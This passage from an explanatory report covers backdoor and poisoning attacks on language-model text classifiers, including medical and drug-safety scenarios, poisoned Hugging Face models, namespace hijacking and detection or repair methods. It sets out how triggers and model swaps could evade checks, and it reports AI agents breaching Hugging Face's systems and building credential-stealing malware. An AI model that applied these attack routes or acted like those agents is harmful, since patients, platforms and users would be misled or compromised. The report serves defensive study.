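An everyday trigger such as "fever" might expose the backdoor. Many patients have a fever, so the backdoor could cause wrong diagnoses in people the attacker never meant to target. DistilBERT, one of the three models, showed signs of this. It diagnosed 78.8 per cent of ordinary cases correctly with the poisoned data, but 93.9 per cent when Afane and colleagues first filtered the data with their defence. A builder who knew what accuracy to expect would notice a gap of 15 points. The other two models had no such gap and were slightly less accurate after filtering.

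Strings that are rare in ordinary text can also be common in medical records. Doctors usually abbreviate cystic fibrosis as "CF", and "cf" is the standard backdoor trigger in the research literature. The version of BERT that Kurita and colleagues poisoned ignores capitalization, so in such a model the notes of every cystic fibrosis patient could contain the trigger. An attacker who used it might give the backdoor away within days.

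The risk also depends on how a hospital fine-tunes the model. Afane and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Their attacks became more effective when they trained all the weights instead, because the poison was in the training examples and the model learnt those more thoroughly. Full fine-tuning might well have the opposite effect when the poison is in the pre-trained weights, because training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, while LoRA leaves the poisoned weights unchanged.

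#### Tables of measurements

Health records also contain tables of measurements, which can be attacked without a language model. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, the trigger is a pattern of missing entries in the table. With 0.4 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the simplest of four models that predict death. An earlier attack, which made small changes to the numbers, needed 3 per cent of the data to be poisoned. Like attacks on card fraud detection, these attacks require access to the victim's training data.

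### Misinformation in medical chatbots

The best-known poisoning study in medicine concerns generated answers, not classification. Alber and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where members of the team work, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, by replacing part of it with false medical statements written by an AI model. Models trained on data that was 0.001 per cent false were significantly more likely to give harmful medical answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 per cent.

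This attack has no trigger, so the false statements can affect anyone who asks about the subject. The attacker only has to put false articles online where companies that collect training text will find them, and doesn't need to get any text into a patient's record. The team showed that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's code, where human visitors wouldn't see them. One of their examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

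The usual medical benchmarks did not reveal the study's poisoned models, just as a test on ordinary emails does not reveal a poisoned spam filter. But the study doesn't show that false statements in the pre-training text would change how a classifier later built on the model labels documents. A program that looks for diabetes in hospital notes learns what counts as a case mainly from its labelled examples.

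The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content in a simulation. Such a checker needs a written claim to examine, so it could not check a program that outputs only "case" or "not a case".

### Who writes a hospital note

Doctors and nurses write most of a patient's record, so it is hard for an outsider to insert the trigger word "brelvic". A member of staff could insert it, but anyone who can write in the record can also falsify it directly, without poisoning a model first. A backdoor would be worth the effort only to someone who wanted to affect many patients at once, for example by putting the trigger in a template that staff paste into their notes.

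Patients can insert a trigger more easily when the program classifies text they write themselves, such as answers to a symptom checker or an online questionnaire. Someone who wanted a particular diagnosis could include the trigger, although claiming the right symptoms would often be enough.

The name of a drug would be a more useful trigger for a company. Ford and colleagues mention drug safety monitoring as one use of electronic records. Suppose a manufacturer tampers with a pre-trained model so that the name of its own drug is the trigger, and a public health agency downloads the model and fine-tunes it to search hospital notes for side effects. The model labels every note that mentions the drug as "no side effect". Doctors type the name when they prescribe the drug, so the company doesn't have to alter any records. The agency would see fewer reports for this drug than for similar ones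 and might conclude that it was safer.

The agency could still find some of the cases without the text. In 29 of the 67 studies that Ford and colleagues reviewed, the program combined the text with codes, laboratory results or prescriptions. Their medians give a rough idea of how much a backdoor could hide. If codes alone find 62 per cent of cases and codes plus text find 78 per cent, silencing the text would remove about a fifth of the cases that the agency would otherwise have found:

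(78 − 62) / 78 ≈ 21%

This assumes that the text can only add cases. The backdoor could hide more cases if the program also lets a note override a code, as it might when the note says that a suspected condition turned out to be something else.

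## How a poisoned model could reach a deployed system, and whether one has

A drug manufacturer that has tampered with a model to hide side effects still has to get the model into the public health agency's software. For this or any other weight-poisoning attack to work, five things must happen:

1. The attacker publishes the tampered model or swaps it for a genuine one.
2. A builder chooses it.
3. The backdoor survives the builder's fine-tuning.
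4. Text containing the trigger reaches the finished classifier.
5. The changed label affects a decision the attacker cares about.

RIPPLES, NeuBA and similar experiments test the third step. They assume the victim has already downloaded the poisoned file, so their results don't show how often real builders would download one. The last two steps vary by system. For example, spammers write their own messages, but an outsider can rarely add a word to a hospital note. The first two steps are much the same for every system, and criminals have already completed both on Hugging Face, though with malicious programs rather than poisoned weights.

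### Copied and abandoned names

The simplest way to get a builder to choose a bad model is to make it look like a good one. OpenAI publishes Privacy Filter, a text filter that detects and redacts personal information (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation that the security company found on Hugging Face in May 2026. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

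A model's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe. The imitation reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

A careful builder would have refused to run the script, but that precaution would not have helped if the impostor had instead offered working weights with a backdoor and no script.

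An attacker can take over a name that its owner has given up instead of imitating one still in use. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address.

They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model get an error, which alerts their developers. But suppose another company buys DentalAI and takes over the model before the account is deleted. Hugging Face then redirects requests to the new owner, and the programs keep working. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect breaks and the same programs fetch the attacker's model without interruption.

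Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the deleted account names and uploaded models containing code that gave them access to the machines that ran them. For the Google test, they created a page for a text classification model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now scans for abandoned models every day, but the researchers warn that the basic problem remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

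Their demonstration ran code and did not flip labels. The same method could also deliver poisoned weights, and an operator whose program kept working after the swap would have little reason to look for them.

### A model for one profession

An attacker who offers a model for one profession, such as dentistry or insurance, has no well-known alternatives to compete with, won't raise suspicion with a low number of downloads, and can guess what users will build. For example, the attacker can expect at least some users of a model for insurance claims to use it to detect fraud. This makes a method like RIPPLES, which requires a guess about the task, more practical.

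The poisoned model might even score best in a comparison on clean text, as the poisoned versions of NanoJev would have. But specialised models have fewer users, so an attacker who wants to influence one particular insurer may wait years without that insurer downloading the model.

### A compromised supplier

An intruder at a trusted supplier could replace a well-known model with a poisoned copy under the same name, and would then not need to persuade anyone to download it. Roblox's chat filter, for instance, depends on a model file from Meta, and many developers get such files through Hugging Face.

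In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's production systems and left a record of more than 17,000 events over a weekend, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) says the AI agent had two ways in and then moved from system to system. The breach makes this route harder to dismiss as theoretical, but Mascellino does not report that the agent altered any model, and access to some of a company's systems doesn't necessarily include the power to change the files it distributes.

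Attackers could also exploit flaws in the software that loads models. The security firm Zafran found three in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The flaws let code from a model's page run on the machine that loaded the model, despite a safeguard against this. Hugging Face fixed them in May. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, a library many builders use to load BERT and its relatives.

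Someone who can run code on a builder's server could alter the classifier there after the builder has finished testing it, and the change might be very small. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model. The method, called Lazarus, needs no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The backdoor made the agent carry out an attacker's command when the trigger appeared, so the experiment doesn't establish that an equally small edit could control a spam filter.

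### Poisoned training text and the 250 documents

An attacker can also poison a model without access to its file, by planting documents in the text the supplier will train on, much of which comes from the public web. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents this takes.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

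With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training text was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. For this model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker might struggle to plant that many, but one person could plant 250.

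The result covers only what Anthropic describes as simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Using 100 documents didn't work, and 250 may not be enough for models much larger than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a finished product. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

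Newer research suggests that such backdoors can survive later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers trained a model on poisoned text, then used three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that types computer commands. The backdoor still produced the attacker's command afterward.

Planted documents would have to work differently against a spam filter, because a spammer gains nothing from a model that writes gibberish, and pre-training text has no "spam" labels to corrupt. The documents would have to make the model represent any text containing the trigger in a fixed way, as NeuBA does. But NeuBA relies on direct control of the training, and the 2025 experiment doesn't show that documents alone could achieve this.

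The same study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to builders of classifiers. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The paper also cites a 2023 attack, closer to label flipping, in which about 100 poisoned examples made another model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

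If the same pattern holds for classifiers, a large company can't rely on its large volume of clean data to dilute a few hundred poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues did find that half a million clean examples disabled their backdoor, but they tested a different situation. Their victim trained on clean data after the poisoning, while the 2025 researchers mixed the clean and poisoned examples together.

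### What attackers did on Hugging Face in 2026

In November 2026 two investigations found more malicious files on Hugging Face. In one, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories, the pages from which users download models, and reported the results for the security site malspark in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives the findings of the other, by the security company JFrog. The download figures for the separate malspark cases come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).

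| Source | Models | What the files did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | Two "uncensored" models from the account Mir2k | Carried a hidden Windows program for spying and theft, and made the model print a command that starts it | 1,946 downloads |
| Düzgün | Three models from the account timdedid | Told AI agents to download and run a script | 482 downloads |
| ThreatRoundup | Fake versions of Llama and Mistral models | Ran code that stole passwords and keys from servers | No known victim |

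The five malicious repositories in the malspark scan had 2,428 downloads in total. The report's title calls these "2400+ victims", but Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected may be lower. Many of the downloads were also less dangerous than they appear, because Mir2k added the command that starts the hidden program only on 26 November, four days after creating the repositories. Anyone who downloaded the files before then got the program without that command.

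Both accounts in the scan altered the chat template, a small piece of code that formats a conversation as input text for a model. In the timdedid models, the template inserted a false system instruction when a user's message contained the words "What is". This resembles a backdoor with a trigger, but it is written in readable code and doesn't involve the model's weights.

A classifier built on BERT normally has no chat template, so the method would not affect it. A filter that runs on a chat model could be more exposed, because an attacker might, for example, alter its template to add an instruction to approve any message containing "brelvic". None of the five models did anything like this.

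The models in the JFrog case could not have given anyone a poisoned classifier. The first contained a credential stealer in place of weights, and the second had no weights. An AI agent had built both, and its first test ran the stealer on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. An earlier JFrog investigation, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, also concerned models that ran code on users' machines, despite the word "backdoor" in its title.

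A model removed from one site may still be available on another. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories from the malspark scan, but the model site Ollama still offered a file identical to one of them, with 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

The scan found five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, but this does not measure the rate of poisoned weights. The tool Düzgün published with the scan looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

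### Microsoft's work on poisoned checkpoints

Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) addressed poisoned weights more directly that month. *Trained to betray* discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack AI agents that write code. Microsoft's summary describes no attack on a real organisation, so it is not evidence that anyone has used the method outside a laboratory.

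Other work on the same kind of target is experimental. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a model through extra training and tested it with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft had not seen the Lazarus method in real use either.

These studies suggest why researchers have shifted their attention away from classifiers. A backdoor in a coding agent can make it run a command on its user's computer, which is worth more to most criminals than a wrong label from a classifier. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that a backdoor may affect planning and tool use as well as classification.

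### No confirmed case in a text classifier

None of the incidents above involved a deployed text classifier with backdoored weights. NeuBA's poisoned classifiers have been available to download from Hugging Face, but they were posted openly and for research.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that no attack has happened than it would be for malware. A program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, and investigators can trace the connection. When a poisoned classifier flips a label, the only trace is a wrong decision that looks like any other mistake. The people who benefit also have no reason to report it.

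How much the silence shows depends on the chance that someone would discover and report an attack. If that chance is 10 per cent for each attack, the probability of hearing about none out of five is

(1 − 0.10)^5 ≈ 59%

If each attack independently had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and reported, the chance that 30 attacks would all go unreported would be about 4 per cent. Under this assumption, a handful of unreported attacks would be unsurprising, but dozens would be unlikely. If the chance of discovery were only 1 per cent, all 30 would go unreported about 74 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured the real chance of discovery, and it probably differs between a comment filter and a legal search, because people can see a comment filter's mistakes but nobody opens the documents a legal search misses.

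The incidents provide some evidence about what attackers want. A thief who hides malware in a model needs only the first two of the five steps, because the malware can work as soon as someone runs it. If each step independently had an even chance of success, the malware would succeed 25 per cent of the time and the label-flipping backdoor about 3 per cent. Malware is also useful to an attacker on almost any computer, while the backdoor is useful only in the right kind of classifier.

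### Cheaper ways to fool a classifier

An attacker who wants to change a label may not need a backdoor. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, used a language model to paraphrase comments and compared how four commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google and Clarifai, classified the original and paraphrased versions. On every service except Google's, most comments originally classified as unsafe were classified as safe after paraphrasing. Translating one sentence of a comment into another language and back had little effect on any of the four services.

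Some of the changed labels were correct, because the paraphrase had removed the abuse. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that paraphrasing had made 35 of them harmless, or about 12 per cent, which is too few to explain the overall result. The tests covered only English, and providers may have updated their models since, but the tests show that somebody with no access to a filter's weights could often get around it.

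Other systems also have weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Spammers have tried to retrain filters with false user reports, and students can prepare passages to impress an essay grader. In a test, a single passage made the untampered Jev model mislabel every support message. Poisoning a model and waiting for the right builder to download it seems slower and less certain than these methods.

An attacker might choose a backdoor over paraphrasing because it can be more reliable. A paraphrase may fail, and each new message needs another one, whereas a working trigger can be reused with little effort and can work on almost every message. That reliability matters little to someone posting abusive comments, who can easily try ten versions of a sentence, but it matters more to a company filing an annual report or a claimant describing an accident, who may have only one chance. However, these attackers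 would also struggle to test their trigger beforehand, so they couldn't be sure it would work.

A backdoor is hard to find in the model, but each use puts the trigger in a text that someone may later read. An attacker who instead paraphrases each message fluently leaves no strange word for a moderator to notice and no trigger that recurs across messages. Using ordinary words or a common name as the trigger would reduce the backdoor's disadvantage.

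Attackers can't rely on rewording when somebody else writes the text. A person who wants a filter to block comments about a tenants' association can't rewrite its members' comments, but a backdoor triggered by the association's name could make the filter block them as written. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to poison the classifier's training data or interfere with the people who use its results.

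## How a backdoor in a text classifier can be found or removed

An operator who builds a comment filter on a downloaded model can look for a backdoor before using the model, after fine-tuning it, and while the filter is running. The first check takes the least effort and involves only the model file.

### Checking where the file came from

A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the string, so an operator can compare the checksum of a downloaded model with the one its publisher announced. Kurita and colleagues suggested this in 2020 because publishers of other software already announce checksums.

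Checksums help against some attacks on model hubs. An operator who records a model's checksum after testing it, and compares later downloads with it, would notice if a stranger had claimed the author's abandoned account name and uploaded something else. Rechecking the copy on the operator's own server would also reveal an intruder's edit to the weights. But someone who takes over a publisher's page can replace both the model and the checksum published there. Digital signatures make that harder because the publisher signs the file with a secret key, which an intruder who controls only the page doesn't have. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

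Checksums and signatures prove only that a file is the one its publisher released. The account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have published a correct checksum and its own valid signature. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a poisoned model. For example, if ClinicalBERT had inherited a backdoor from BioBERT or BERT, a signature on it would still be valid.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, recommends checking a model's origin, sourcing data carefully, filtering inputs and monitoring continuously. It also recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. These recommendations don't oblige an email provider or an insurer to find out who trained its model.

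### Trying every word

Once the operator has fine-tuned the model, its labels can reveal a trigger. Kurita and colleagues proposed a scan that inserts one word into a sample of texts and measures the word's label flip rate, which is the share of texts that change to a given label. The scan repeats this for every word in the vocabulary, then compares each word's flip rate with how often the word occurs in a large collection of books. An invented example for a film-review classifier, using 200 negative reviews, shows why the scan needs both numbers.

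| Inserted word | Occurrences in the books | Reviews that become "positive" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000,000 | 4% | Ordinary mistakes |
| excellent | 30,000 | 35% | A word of praise |
| gusset | 400 | 5% | A rare word with no effect |
| cf | 400 | 100% | A possible trigger |

"Excellent" flips many reviews for a good reason, and "gusset" is as rare as "cf". Only "cf" is both rare and powerful.

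In the 2020 tests, the triggers stood out clearly from other rare words in sentiment and toxicity classification. They stood out less in spam detection because the attack had been weaker there, which gave the triggers lower flip rates.

Scanning for single-word triggers would cost about $48 at the rate Valdes Gonzalez measured, since testing each of the 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary on 200 texts takes six million classifications. Testing all 900 million possible two-word phrases the same way would cost about $1.4 million. The scan also doesn't cover triggers that aren't on a word list, such as a writing style, a sentence structure, or a made-up word like "brelvic", which BERT splits into pieces.

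### Searching for phrases and styles

Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor's trigger without trying every phrase. A program inserts an arbitrary string into many texts and adjusts the string step by step to push the classifier towards giving them all the same label. If a short string makes the classifier give nearly every text that label, the model may have a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues describe a programme that ran competitions in which research teams had to separate poisoned models from clean ones. It scored teams by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In two rounds on sentiment classifiers in 2021, two teams using trigger inversion scored 0.94 and 0.95 in the first round, and 0.94 and 0.79 in the second. The first round is poor evidence because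 some of its supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned.

In the later round, the eight detectors that met the organisers' standard correctly judged 92.0 per cent of the models without a trigger and 84.8 per cent of those with one. They did worse on models with high training accuracy, the ones operators would most like to use. In a separate round on question-answering models, detectors correctly judged 90.9 per cent of the models with single-word triggers but only 76.7 per cent of those with phrase triggers.

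Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, so triggers that are writing styles remain a problem. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the model instead of searching for the trigger. It slightly adjusts the weights so that a few ordinary texts get a particular label, then runs the adjusted model on other texts. If the model is clean, the adjustment has little effect on these other texts. If the model is poisoned, the adjustment tends to activate the part of the network that normally responds to the trigger, and most of the other texts get the same label too.

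To detect a backdoor, CLIBE needs access to the classifier's weights and ordinary texts related to its task, but no examples of the trigger. In tests on four classification tasks, with triggers based on style, sentence structure or machine-written text, its average F1 score was above 0.90 and its average AUC was above 0.95.

Zeng and colleagues also examined 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one with a high probability of containing a backdoor. They sent the evidence to Hugging Face. The finding may be the closest thing to a real case, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour or used the model in a working filter. Models can also pick up exploitable shortcuts by accident. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of an image model that always associates cows with grass.

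### Subtracting the original weights

An operator who suspects a modified copy of BERT can subtract the genuine model's weights to see what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes an earlier method, E-PUR, that does this for word embeddings. It divides the size of the change in each word's embedding by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1, and E-PUR then reset the outliers. E-PUR should work well against RIPPLES but not against the attack by Shen and colleagues, whose backdoor doesn't depend on altered embeddings.

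Khilar looks for the trigger in the layers. For each token k, the method multiplies the change in the weights, ΔW, by the token's usual representation at that layer, x(k). The size of the result shows how strongly the fine-tuning affected that token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

These raw scores are nearly useless alone, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model tend to give high scores to the same tokens. The method therefore compares each score with the token's average, μ(k), and standard deviation, s(k), across clean fine-tunes:

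z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the word "answer" scores 9 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z-score is then 0.5. The word "ledger" scores only 4, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 6 and it ranks far above "answer".

In one experiment the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 models with an ordinary backdoor, without running them. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor, they wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been fine-tuned at a lower learning rate, and adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed the false alarms.

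The models had only about 360 million weights and answered questions about capital cities instead of classifying text. Performance on larger models is uncertain. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

The method also needs a trusted base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it. An operator who has these could often fine-tune the trusted model instead of using the suspect one, so the comparison is most useful when the suspect model's training would be hard to repeat, such as training on patient records. If the backdoor was already in the base model, subtraction would cancel it out and the comparison would miss it.

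### A scanner for models that generate text

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) works on GPT-like models, which write text one token at a time. Backdoored models of this kind tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with special formatting tokens so that it reproduces fragments of its training text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them using three signs:

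- The model's attention concentrates on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes much less random when the string is present.
- Partial or damaged versions of the string also work.

The third sign suggests that the 2020 word scan might sometimes catch one word of a phrase, though Microsoft did not test that.

The scanner needs the model's files but no extra training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, a range that includes Roblox Guard and CoPE but not the larger of the two models behind Thomson. The scanner doesn't apply to BERT or the model under Roblox's chat filter because they don't generate text this way.

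It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A moderation label is one, which should help, but a moderation model's output is rarely very random even without a trigger, so the second sign may be weaker.

Triggers based on a topic may also escape detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling idea, without the full scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it if used as a prompt.

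### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one in 10,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 95 of these. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

or about one in 106. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models, and the result depends heavily on it. If one in 100 models from a certain kind of account were poisoned, about half the alarms would be real.

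The assumed scanner is also better than some real ones. With the rates from the 2021 sentiment round (84.8 per cent detection and 8.0 per cent false alarms), only about one alarm in 950 would be real. The test of Microsoft's scanner on 13 clean models is too small to show that its false alarm rate is low enough. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have a reasonable chance of passing all 13:

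0.8^13 ≈ 5.5%

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of clean models, a tester would need to run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Tests are often much smaller. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labelled three poisoned models "backdoored" but also labelled all five clean models "suspicious".

False alarms matter less to a small email provider than to a model hub. The provider can discard a flagged model and download another with little effort, even if the alarm was false. A hub with 3.27 million models would have about 32,700 false alarms at a rate of 1 per cent, and each would cast suspicion on someone's work. The hub could run a second test on the flagged models. If that test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, nearly half of the models that failed both tests would have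 a backdoor. But an accidental shortcut in a clean model might well cause false alarms in both tests.

### Removing a backdoor

The safest response to a confirmed backdoor is usually to fine-tune a different pre-trained model, which takes little compute for a model the size of BERT. Repair makes more sense for a specialised model that the operator can't easily replace.

Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, but it can easily remove useful ones too. Reese and colleagues report that, in a test on image classifiers for street signs, attacks still succeeded 24 per cent of the time after simple pruning. Accuracy on clean images after pruning was 71 per cent for the poisoned models and 51 per cent for models that had never had a backdoor, so pruning after a false alarm could ruin a good classifier. With a more elaborate method,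 which corrected the network's internal signals, the attack success rate was 7 per cent and accuracy on clean images was 96 to 98 per cent. These figures may not carry over to text.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. It nearly erased the one in Tong and colleagues' poisoned grader, and a higher learning rate sometimes helps. But the RIPPLES and NeuBA attacks are designed to survive ordinary fine-tuning, so the operator may need to fine-tune on examples that contain the trigger and have the correct label.

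*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such examples. The method first trains a classifier on the suspect data and infers the likely target label from how the classifier's confidence changes during training. Llama-3.3-70B then analyses the texts with that label, guesses the trigger and adds it to other texts, using the classifier's responses to refine its guess. Training the classifier on the altered texts with their original labels breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

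The table gives results in per cent for BERT on film reviews. It also includes ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text look unnatural.

| Trigger | Attack success: no defence | ONION | BadLLM-TG | Clean accuracy: no defence | ONION | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95.9 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 91.1 |
| Sentence | 99.2 | 86.8 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Biblical style | 70.1 | 71.1 | 25.1 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
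| Sentence structure | 94.6 | 94.8 | 14.4 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 70.3 |

ONION is useful only against the rare-word trigger. BadLLM-TG works against all four triggers, but with the last one the classifier loses 20 points of accuracy and would probably be unusable. Across all three datasets, which also covered hate speech and news, BadLLM-TG reduced average attack success from 93.3 to 14.3 per cent and average accuracy from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent.

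Reese and colleagues combine the two effects in a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in attack success by the share of accuracy that remains. For those averages it is

(93.3 − 14.3) / 93.3 × 88.6 / 91.9 ≈ 0.82

For the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews it is only 0.66. A perfect repair would score 1.

BadLLM-TG is not well suited to defending against the 2020 attack because it needs the poisoned training data. In these tests, 20 per cent of the examples were poisoned. An email provider that downloads poisoned weights and fine-tunes them on its own clean messages doesn't have any poisoned examples.

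Finding one trigger also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor can be fully removed. In experiments on language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate the same backdoor. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the attack still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, where the internal features that respond to the trigger don't necessarily control the switch. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

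### Asking the classifier to explain itself

If a backdoor gets past all these checks, the operator may still catch it in use. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) presents a check for language models that return a short explanation with each label. The operator needs only 256 ordinary texts to set the threshold, and doesn't need the model's weights or training data.

The check measures how much of the explanation comes from the text. G₁ is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that also appear in the text, and G₂ measures how similar the explanation is to the closest clause. The score, which Liu and Zou call Groundedness Drift, is

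D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

Suppose a harmless comment reads "What time is the meeting on Tuesday?" and the explanation is "Asks the time of the meeting". Two of the explanation's three meaningful words appear in the comment, so D is at most 0.33. An abusive comment with a trigger might get the label "not toxic" and the explanation "A friendly greeting to readers", which shares no words with the comment, so D is close to 1. The operator sends comments with unusually high values of D to a person.

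Liu and Zou poisoned two models with 7 billion weights and tested four kinds of attack on five datasets. On toxic comments, only 1.3 to 1.9 per cent of the attacks got through, and the check wrongly flagged 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of the clean texts. It did badly with one combination of model and attack on news topics, where about half the attacks got through.

With a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, the imagined news site would have to review about 300 more comments a day, which would double its moderators' work. In return, the moderators would probably see nearly all of the attacker's "brelvic" comments, which a daily random check would usually miss. The site could do this only if its filter used a model that explains its decisions, so a fine-tuned BERT, which returns only labels and scores, would not work.

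### Attackers who know the defence

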